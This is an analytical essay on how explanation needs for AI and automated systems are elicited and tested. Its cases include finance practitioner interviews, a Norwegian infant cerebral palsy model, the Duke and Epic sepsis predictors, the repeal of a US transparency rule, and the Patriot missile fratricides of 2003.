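In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) report on interviews held between April and November 2025 with twenty people who use, build or oversee AI in finance. Twelve worked at banks (including two development banks), five at AI vendors, two at consultancies and one at an electronic-money issuer. Seven managed technical projects, six held leadership posts, four were analysts, two were non-technical managers and one was a developer. No customers took part. The abstract mentions regulators, but only two listed participants had regulatory duties, both within their own firms.

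The interviewers asked each person to rank five considerations (accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed) and to defend the order. "Ease of understanding" was their term for explainability, meaning how well a decision maker can grasp why a model produced an output. Evite and colleagues didn't tally the rankings, because the sample was small and the exercise was mainly a way to get people talking. They conclude from people's reasons that staff treat accuracy and compliance as preconditions, that adoption then depends on ease of understanding, and that cost and speed limit what is practical.

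A tally of the rankings could easily have been misleading. P2, a project manager at a bank, ranked compliance first and called it "a given anyhow", while other participants ranked it low because they too took it for granted.

The items also overlap. P11, who certifies AI systems, said that a financial system without explainability would not get approval, so compliance already includes an explanation, though one for an auditor. Someone who ranks compliance above ease of understanding may be putting the auditor's explanation ahead of the user's. The paper also calls accuracy and compliance "non-negotiable", which is a little strong, since it reports cases in which participants put ease of understanding ahead of either.

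The interviewers asked which tasks made explanations matter more, but the paper gives no task-by-task answer. Several tasks do come up in the quotations:

- **Answering an auditor or regulator.** P9, who worked in an Asian market with light regulation, rarely had to explain how a model works because nobody asked.
- **Telling someone the outcome.** P11 said the last step needs only a short reason, such as a balance that is too low. Tracing the decision back through earlier steps takes more technical detail, because the readers are then developers and auditors.
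- **Checking a chatbot's answer.** P2 wanted proof that the answer came from the source document. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) likewise lists source tracing among the improvements that regulated industries need from AI tools for drafting design documents.
- **Defending a model to colleagues.** P6 had to do this for a credit-scoring model that used unconventional inputs, such as how often clients logged in to the bank's app.

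P6 showed the business team plots from SHAP, a widely used method of *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. The team could not follow the plots because they were used to regression coefficients, which give each input one fixed weight, whereas SHAP scores vary from client to client. P6 ended up sorting the inputs by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex relation to the score. P10, a manager at an AI vendor, described using language models to put such scores into plain words, and P16 stressed the need for manual checks of the results. Such checks are sensible because a plausible paraphrase can still misrepresent the model being explained.

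These accounts fit the view that the explanation a person needs depends on what they have to do next. But there is some evidence that people in the same role have different needs in different workplaces. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) compared machine operators, team leaders and process engineers at two manufacturing plants. Operators at the plant for interior fittings wanted explanations much more often than operators at the window plant, who would probably ask only after a production problem or a defect.

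### Eight specialists and a truck's side guard

Requirements engineering (RE) is the discipline software developers use to turn needs into specifications. Its three main steps are finding out what people need (elicitation), writing it down precisely (specification) and checking that the result is right (validation). In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual techniques work for explanations at Daimler Truck. Their scenario was Active Side Guard Assist, a safety feature covered by a United Nations regulation on detecting bicycles in a vehicle's blind spot.

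The eight participants were three development engineers, two product engineers, a safety engineer and two researchers. They thought aloud as they worked so that the study team could record where they got stuck.

1. For elicitation, one group held interviews, one brainstormed and one used task analysis, which breaks work into steps to find out what each step requires. The researchers and participants then merged the results into one document.
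2. For specification, the participants regrouped and wrote the needs as structured sentences, drew them as use-case diagrams, or mapped how goals help and hinder one another.
3. For validation, they walked through the requirements, gave structured feedback on them or compared them with regulations.

The problems began with the word "explanation", which participants understood differently depending on their background and role. The brainstorming group drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. The task-analysis group couldn't tell where in the workflow an explanation belonged. The resulting requirements were vague, and participants didn't know how to make them measurable. By the validation step, participants were often discussing whether a requirement was clearly worded, and they lost sight of whether an explanation would help anyone understand or decide. Habiba and colleagues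 argue that such problems accumulate because no validation technique can fix a requirement that was unclear from the start.

The listed participants include no truck drivers or driver trainers. The paper notes a lack of legal experts, which left participants guessing at what regulatory terms meant. The study therefore shows how specialists struggle to write explanation requirements for other people, but it provides little evidence of what drivers need.

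As a remedy, the researchers propose a framework that would add to existing techniques. It would make trade-offs explicit, trace each explanation need through all three steps, and reconcile what stakeholders expect with what is technically and legally possible. They have not developed it yet, but intend to do so from these results and then discuss it with the same practitioners in focus groups. Better tracing would probably help with the vagueness, but it would not add a driver's needs to a document that began without them, so the choice of participants matters at least as much as the process.

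### Needs that appear only in use

Asking the right people may not be enough either. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed for 18 months a Norwegian development team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from a three-minute video. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*. Specially trained clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old, and they rely heavily on what one of them called a "gut feeling".

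The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. They had little experience of AI, and they were thinking about real patients. So the team gave three clinicians a working prototype that showed a risk score with no explanation, hoping the clinicians would ask about what was missing. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw each score only after they had decided on further treatment.

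The model gave the first infant a 1% risk, and the clinicians agreed and shrugged. The second infant's score was also 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried and planned to call the child back. One of them, called Hanne in the paper, asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen".

The developers then spent three days watching how clinicians reach a judgement. During one disagreement, a clinician who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed ten seconds of video for two sceptical colleagues. She pointed and made questioning noises but never described what she saw, and after the third replay they agreed with her. The developers guessed that the model could prompt the same kind of replay, so for the third infant they added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window to help clinicians find and rewatch the high-risk moments. Hanne did so, found a clenched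 fist, and explained that without other signs it was usually a coincidence.

The graph surprised the developers, who had expected clinicians to want a technical explanation of how the model worked. In later interviews, several developers realised that they wanted such an explanation themselves, because they felt responsible for whether the predictions were right. They had assumed that the users wanted the same.

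"Don't know what they need" slightly overstates the result. Hanne described her need quite precisely once she saw a prediction she doubted. The clinicians couldn't predict such needs without a specific case, and cases where they agreed with the model didn't reveal them either. This casts doubt on the wishes that the Playbook's participants stated, although many of those participants had years of experience with such systems.

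Interviews are still useful. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025), a comparison by Obaidi and colleagues, found them more efficient than focus groups or surveys, though Sporsem and colleagues point out that it did not include observation. Interviews may well be the best way to ask people what they need, but they may still miss what a prototype brings out.

Researchers can't always build a prototype, and scenarios are one substitute. *Toward Stakeholder Driven Explainability for Ethically Constrained Physical AI* describes a study in which people discussed ten ethical dilemmas involving autonomous emergency-response drones. The participants included ethics experts, people with experience of autonomous systems or of operations, and community members without special expertise. The analysis produced seven categories of requirement, four of which covered familiar concerns, such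 as the rationale for a decision. The other three covered real-time communication during an operation, the accountability of institutions, and where the machine's authority to decide ends and a person's begins. Scenarios seem good at raising such questions, which might never come up when people test a prototype on one routine task. But participants still have to imagine how they would react.

Developers need such substitutes at nuclear sites, for example, because nobody would run an unexplained prototype there to see what operators ask. Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) studied explanations in nuclear facilities through interviews in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*. In 2025, Taylor and a different group of co-authors followed it with a nuclear case study on eliciting explainability requirements for safety-critical systems, which Habiba and colleagues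 cite among work that supports particular steps of the process.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends drawing on representative samples of all stakeholders and involving operators in designing and evaluating explanations. It also warns that too much detail could delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment. An operator in an emergency may not have time to replay a video, as the Norwegian clinicians did, so the graph that worked in the clinic could be unsuitable for a control room.

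### Data, features and model internals

Hoffman and colleagues found that their participants asked more about a system's data than about its algorithms. The Norwegian study supports this for users. Hanne wanted to see the stretch of video behind the score and did not ask how the network had processed it. The developers, however, wanted to know what patterns the model had learned. The evidence from finance is mixed. P2 cared about source documents, but P6's business colleagues wanted to know how each input affected the score, which is partly a question about the model.

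"Data" also has more than one meaning. The Playbook's participants often meant the data that developers had used to train a system, while Hanne meant the input for one child. An explanation built from *features*, the input variables a model relies on, is only as clear as those features. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the model refused a loan because "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but few could say what "character" measures.

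To measure this, Rossberg and colleagues developed a questionnaire with 1,440 adults from six English-speaking countries. Each person rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending, such as personality score, total cholesterol and debt. The final version has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, and people rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Statistical analysis split the statements into those about what the feature means and how people measure it, and those about whether it is a sensible basis for the prediction. For numerical features, average agreement was 4.03 with "I know what this feature represents" but 3.51 with the statement that the feature should be used to predict the outcome. P6's app logins are probably an example of this gap, since anyone can understand what a login is and still wonder what it has to do with credit.

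The scale has two weaknesses as a measure of understanding. It records only how well people think they understand, and its second group of statements mixes understanding with approval, as in "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". An applicant might understand how a lender uses her postcode but think it unfair, and her low score would then look like confusion. The final wording is odd because the researchers had earlier set aside a focus-group suggestion about fairness on the grounds that it did not concern understanding.

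The scale also doesn't independently support the finding about data, because Rossberg and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues as a reason for asking about inputs, and their participants never had to choose between learning about inputs and learning about the model. The scale does suggest that telling people about the inputs may not satisfy them if they don't know what those inputs mean.

### From a wish to a testable requirement

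In the Playbook's vocabulary, "Clinicians want to see what the model has seen" is a desirement. In 2019, Köhl and colleagues proposed making such wishes precise with a sentence template in which a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to some aspect of the thing to be explained. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* describes a template built around the explanation's audience and purpose. Adding the purpose is useful because the same clinician may want an explanation for different reasons.

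Applied to the cerebral palsy model, the two ideas give roughly this:

| Part of the requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| Target group | Clinicians trained to assess infants for cerebral palsy |
| Context | After their own examination, when they compare it with the model's score |
| Thing to be explained | The risk score for one infant |
| Aspect | Which moments of the video have a high predicted risk |
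| Purpose | Deciding whether to revise their own assessment |

This is much clearer than the original wish, but nobody can test it because it doesn't define success. The next step is to name a function. Sporsem and colleagues call the kind of specification needed here an *evaluative requirement*. It states what evidence a system must show and what users must be able to do with that evidence, so that they can compare the output with their own judgement. In this case, the system must show the predicted risk for every five-second window and let the clinician replay any of them.

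Three tests could then follow, each of which checks something the others miss:

1. A software tester selects windows on the graph and checks that the right stretch of video plays.
2. A developer removes the high-risk windows from a video and checks whether the overall score falls. If it doesn't, the graph is a poor guide to what drives the score.
3. Clinicians assess old videos of children whose diagnosis is now known, and which the developers did not use to train the model. They see some predictions with the graph and some with the overall score alone, and the set includes predictions that are wrong. The graph passes if it helps them reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones, by a margin that the hospital sets in advance.

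The third test measures *appropriate reliance*, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It is also the most expensive test. *Exploring the means to measure explainability* offers 22 heuristics that experts can apply more cheaply, without users, and 35 metrics and questionnaires for user studies. Expert checks could catch a confusing graph early, but they can't show how it affects a diagnosis.

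The Norwegian team judged the graph mainly by whether clinicians trusted and used the predictions. The eighth infant's case shows why that standard is risky. The model gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely. The paper doesn't report the eventual diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the model had prompted a useful second look or unnecessary worry. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to believe the model reasons as they do, and then doubt themselves when its prediction differs from theirs.

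The requirement also applies only to the group named in it. Replaying a clenched fist helps someone trained to know when it matters, but a clinician without that training would need a different explanation.

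## Nurses, physicians and a sepsis alarm at Duke

Sepsis Watch, a system used at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, estimates which patients in the emergency department are about to develop sepsis, an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. A nurse saw the score and telephoned a physician, who had to decide what to do without seeing it, whereas in the Norwegian clinic the people who saw the model's score also assessed the child. Sepsis Watch went into routine use even though its developers made no deliberate effort to explain its scores.

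Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe how this happened in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). They built and evaluated the system, so they had a stake in its success. Duke Health paid for the work, and a company licensed the model in July 2019. But one of them, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, had separate funding to study the staff. The research included 27 interviews and more than thirty hours of observation.

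### From a risk score to a telephone call

Sepsis has no single accepted definition, and specialists who review the same cases often disagree about which patients had it. Treatment is more uniform. Since 2015, US hospitals have had to report how well they follow a federal protocol with dozens of steps in the six hours after detection.

An earlier alarm at Duke opened a pop-up window in the electronic record, more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Front-line physicians proposed trying again in 2016. To avoid alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms that go off too often, the team had a nurse screen the alerts first.

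The team developed the new model on about 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Its inputs include the patient's age and earlier illnesses, along with vital signs, laboratory results and medication, which change during a visit. The model combines a statistical method for handling irregularly timed measurements with a recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences. It estimates the patient's risk of meeting the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours.

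The work around the model went as follows:

1. The model updated its scores every hour. Patients above 60% appeared in red on an iPad. A separate check, every five minutes, showed patients who already met the sepsis criteria in black.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the iPad and telephoned the emergency physician in charge of each red or black patient.
3. The physician decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat it.
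4. Only after the call did the nurse move the patient to the "screened" or the "treatment" page. For patients in treatment, the nurse then tracked the remaining steps of the protocol.

Nurses began reviewing patients this way on 5 November 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that, on average, 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven were at high risk, so the nurses had at most about twenty patients a day to call about.

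At the 60% threshold, only one in five of the patients the model flagged as high-risk turned out to have sepsis (a positive predictive value of 20%), so a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A nurse has to know this to present a warning fairly, and she can learn it from a test of the model's performance without knowing how the network works.

### What each role needed

Nurses needed reasons they could give physicians. When doctors asked why the AI had picked out a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

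The nurses found their own solution, which the design team had not planned. Before calling, they read through the patient's chart so that they could present the whole clinical picture and answer questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence".

The nurse then gave the physician reasons to examine the patient. These were not an account of the model's reasoning, and the findings she mentioned may have had little to do with the score. As with the tetracycline rule, that is acceptable as long as nobody presents them as the model's reasons. The risk is that someone who opens a chart because of a red flag may find something worrying in it even when the flag is wrong, as four out of five were. Sendak and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

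The physician needed a reason to act on this particular patient and first had to decide whether the patient had sepsis. A blood pressure reading or a laboratory result matters a great deal for that decision. Sendak and colleagues say they gave explainability low priority partly because the rules call for standard treatment of sepsis whatever its cause, but that argument applies only after the diagnosis. They come close to conceding this in their conclusion, where they write that model outputs "do not need to be explainable" but that clinical decisions need justification, and that connecting the two takes considerable work.

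Clinicians elsewhere have also wanted more than a score. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined why clinicians had abandoned a sepsis predictor in their record system. They concluded that such a tool should help with the steps before the final decision. Their prototype showed how uncertain a prediction was and suggested laboratory tests that would reduce that uncertainty. Six clinicians evaluated it and responded well, but the researchers did not test it on patients in a working hospital.

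Hospital leaders needed evidence that the system performed well and was safe. The usual measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Sepsis Watch had an AUC of 0.882 on hospital stays that the team had held back from training and 0.943 on six months of later emergency visits.

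The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets for improvement and talked openly about switching the system off if it missed them. An external board that included clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer oversaw safety. These commitments gave leaders some protection against a model that ranked patients well but did not improve their care. The 2019 paper appeared before the trial had results, so it describes how Duke got staff to use the system but does not report how many patients benefited.

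Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, which the team based partly on drug labels, summarising the model's purpose, test results and limits. It warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the team had not trained or tested it on patients there, and told staff to stop using it if performance deteriorated. It also stated that the model gives no rationale for high scores. The sheet is a global explanation that covers where the model works and where it may not, but includes almost nothing about how the model computes a score.

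Sendak and colleagues, citing Elish's *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), note that different stakeholders valued different kinds of evidence. They showed some audiences the number of alerts per hour and others the histories of individual patients, including patients the model had got wrong.

### Trust in colleagues

Other people did much of the persuading at Duke. The clinical lead had spent several years reviewing sepsis cases and discussing treatment failures across the hospital. Two rapid response nurses helped design the system. The first four users, clinical experts who had worked on the system, tried it for three months before launch, which prepared them to train others. During the first two weeks, project staff sat with nurses on their shifts and trained them one to one.

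After launch, a committee of physicians, nurses and managers met monthly to deal with complaints from front-line staff. Two months into the pilot, the team released a new version of the interface in response to feedback. Duke also created a full-time post for working with the clinicians and departments involved. Nurses at Duke could put questions to the people who had built the system, whereas the access requirements in the *Stakeholder Playbook* were mostly wishes.

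Physicians had less of this contact. The team presented at their faculty meetings, concentrating on the nurse's role and the calls to expect, but many physicians still didn't know about the system in the first weeks, and the nurses had to compensate. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) reports that nurses did most of the "repair work" that made the technology fit the hospital, including the emotional labour of telling doctors about risk scores tactfully. PS News (2023) notes in its account of the study that a nurse who rings a physician to suggest a diagnosis upsets the usual hierarchy. Nurses also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*.

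The developers had avoided the difficult job of explaining a neural network, and part of that job fell to nurses, who had to justify the network's warnings to sceptical doctors. Elish and Watkins object that organisations tend to overlook and undervalue this work.

Trust in colleagues is also a poor test of a model. A respected physician can vouch for a bad system in good faith, and a friendly project team can make people less likely to doubt it. Sendak and colleagues suspect that staff trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted. It probably helped that the physicians examined the patients themselves and that the monthly committee discussed cases that had gone wrong.

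The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that explanations would have added nothing. Sarro's difficulty suggests that an explanation could have helped her. Still, the case is good evidence that a hospital can bring an unexplained model into routine care if it spends two and a half years and a lot of staff time on the people who work with it.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a later study of a different system, is consistent with the nurse's importance. Published in 2024, it compared care in two emergency departments before and after they introduced a sepsis model. Full compliance with the treatment protocol rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the rate of in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported alerting the patient's clinician in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Other changes over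 the same period could have contributed to these improvements, and nurses may have been more likely to alert clinicians about patients who were visibly ill.

Other hospitals can adopt the Duke model more easily than they can reproduce the relationships around it. Researchers have since tested the model on records from four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. But installing the model does not give a hospital the clinical lead's reputation or developers who work nearby.

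### The model that came with the record system

Most hospitals buy their models. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a sepsis model inside its record software. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It was a penalised logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results. Someone who has the weights can read such a model much more easily than a neural network, but Epic's model was proprietary. Unlike Duke's model, which was opaque because of its complexity, Epic's was opaque mainly because a company owned it.

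In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

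Patient Safety Solutions summarises the other main results as a sensitivity of 33% (the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged) and a specificity of 83% (the share of other cases that it correctly left alone). Applied to 1,000 stays, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |

So about one alert in eight was right, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. These figures can't be used to rank it against Sepsis Watch, because the two studies used different patients and different definitions of sepsis.

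Explanations of individual alerts would not have revealed the larger problem, because a patient whom the model misses sets off no alert for a nurse to question. Only someone who compares all the patients' scores with what later happened to them can find those 47 cases.

Epic said that customers could find accuracy figures for its sepsis prediction model, and information about the model's training, on its UserWeb site, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But a buyer couldn't tell from other hospitals' figures how well the model would work on its own patients.

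The figures also depended on what Epic counted as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. The researchers considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). To interpret the range on the fact sheet, a buyer therefore had to know how Epic had labelled its data.

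*The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the study, called for outside validation of proprietary models before hospitals use them widely. Epic overhauled the model the following year. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that the company was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and making the model less dependent on whether a clinician had already ordered antibiotics. That dependence matters because an alarm that follows an antibiotic order alerts the physician to something she already suspects. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

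### Whether testing can replace explanation

Some writers on medicine conclude that hospitals should ask for proof that a model works and worry less about why it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. He argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or mistaken, so careful testing is a better guide than a plausible account of the mechanism.

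In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) give a different reason: current explanation methods are unreliable for individual decisions. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model but not what about that part mattered, so the clinician fills in the rest from her own expectations. They recommend thorough validation instead, but still consider explanation methods useful to developers and auditors examining a model's general behaviour.

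Sendak and colleagues compare a model with a laboratory test. Physicians use blood results every day without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces them. They know how often the test is wrong, and they rely on regulators to keep laboratories up to standard. The title of their paper comes from a team member's remark that the human body is itself a black box, so it seems odd to demand an explanation of the software when medicine can't explain the disease.

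The case for testing over explanation depends on independent testing, on similar patients and with a sensible definition of the disease. Sendak and colleagues describe the regulation of machine learning in health care as still at an early stage, which leaves most of the checking to each hospital. Hundreds of hospitals already had Epic's model when Wong and colleagues published their results.

A dangerous model can also pass testing. Caruana and colleagues (2015), whom Sendak and colleagues cite, described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived, so the prediction matched past records and would have passed conventional validation. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. The researchers noticed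 the problem because they could read what the model had learned about asthma.

This example supports explanation for developers and evaluators, whose job is to find such faults before patients are at risk. It doesn't show that the physician on the telephone needs the network explained to her. She needs a way to tell whether this patient is the one in five, which an average can't provide. At Duke, the nurse's reading of the chart and the physician's own examination provided it. Testing can therefore replace much of what hospital leaders might want from an explanation, but the clinician still needs reasons that concern the patient.

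### The rise and repeal of the US disclosure rule

For a time, federal rules required vendors to tell hospitals more about their predictive tools. In December 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced the first transparency requirements for AI and other predictive algorithms in certified health software, which supports care at more than 96% of hospitals (HHS, 2023). From January 2025, certified software that offered a tool such as a sepsis alert had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

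The rule applied to what vendors supplied as part of their certified products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it did not cover tools that customers developed themselves, so it probably would not have applied to Sepsis Watch, which was built in-house.

In December 2025, the department proposed to drop the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the department cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members are among the buyers, asked the department to keep the decision-support rules unchanged. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks.

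One reason was that developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information (National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*). Developers had an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe. A nurse who needs to call about a patient has no time to read 31 fields, and Duke's team gave its nurses a single page.

It is a weak reason for repeal, however, because the people who choose a model, test it and decide when to switch it off have far more use for information about its training data and its definition of sepsis than bedside clinicians do. They were always more likely to read the page, and may have done so even if nurses did not.

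The attributes had limits even for them. The vendor wrote the attributes, and a vendor's own performance figures can't replace a local test, as Michigan's results show. Epic's customers had access to such figures before the rule existed, and many adopted the model anyway. The rule added a standard list, so a buyer did not have to know in advance what to ask.

Hospitals now have to obtain the same facts through their contracts, and Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements. A university hospital with its own data scientists can insist on the information and check it against its own records. A small hospital without the staff or bargaining power will more often have to rely on what the vendor tells it.

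## Patriot missile crews and training that left out failures

The US Army knew from its own tests that its Patriot air-defence system sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aircrew.

Much of the public record on the training comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. After the accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory what had caused them, and Hawley led the work. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that he had warned the Army in 1992, so he had some reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. But two inquiries that he did not run also criticised what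 the Army had taught its crews. The British Ministry of Defence published one as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, conducted the other. The US authorities classified their full reports, so the public account has gaps.

### A rule-based system with two modes

Patriot was rule-based automation, not machine learning. Its computer sorted each *track*, the radar record of one moving object, using criteria that people had programmed. According to the Ministry of Defence, the criteria for a hostile missile included the object's flight profile and its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things the system analysed.

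Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and early studies found its rules too brittle for the unusual and ambiguous cases that arise there. The Army's initial guidance was that units should not use the automatic mode.

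That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot units had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control every step. In Hawley's account, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it began to rely on the automatic mode. Yet a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had traced a Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to a software problem (cited in Ding, 2024).

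### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

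The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the identification signal, got no reply and fired, as the rules of engagement allowed in self-defence. The silence must have looked like confirmation, but it was weak evidence because the computer's criteria already included a missing reply.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes, but for the whole period from classification to the aircraft's destruction. The Ministry's figure is probably the best, since the inquiry had witness statements from both countries. On any of these figures, the crew had no time to ask an engineer how the classification worked.

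The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile may kill a crew that waits. The crew needed a specific reason to doubt the symbol before taking that risk, such as knowing that a jet descending towards a nearby base can briefly look like a missile. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

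### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before units fired any missile. They had the units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it could track and classify targets but not fire at them.

According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But only the standby setting had kept the system from firing, so when the order took the launchers off standby, the first available one fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

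The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would set off. Knowing why the computer had reported a missile might have made him suspicious, but he more urgently needed to know what the system would do next, which is one of the questions in Hoffman and colleagues' table. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the Patriot missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

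### Who knew about the misclassifications

In 2007, Hawley described a review of test reports and human-factors assessments going back some twenty years, which his team had undertaken to find out how the Army had missed these problems. Together with his own recollections, it gives this picture of the years before the war:

| Group | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testers | A series of tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks | Treated the crew's performance as secondary to hardware and software |
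| Program office and manufacturer | Test results pointed to unreliable classification | Fixed the problem only partly in software upgrades and kept looking for technical solutions |
| Human-factors assessors | Signs of operator problems had begun to appear in tests | Raised no alarm |
| Training developers | Hawley had warned some of them in 1992 about the automatic mode | Did not act on the warning |
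| Unit commanders and crews | Possibly nothing about the test results | Went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles |

Hawley is unsure whether users heard about the problems, but writes that if they did, they took little effective action. The public reports also do not show what, if anything, the manufacturer told the Army's trainers.

The developers assumed that operators would make up for the known weakness in classification, but nobody tested whether they could. The safeguard therefore depended on the operators' training, which did not mention the weakness.

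Hawley's explanation is largely administrative. When a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan before the Army will release the system to units, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. There was no such procedure for faults in training. After a test of new Patriot software in about 2006, the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands that ran the Army's schools and unit training. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to reply. This happened after the accidents, so it doesn't prove what became of the earlier test results, though the same gap probably contributed.

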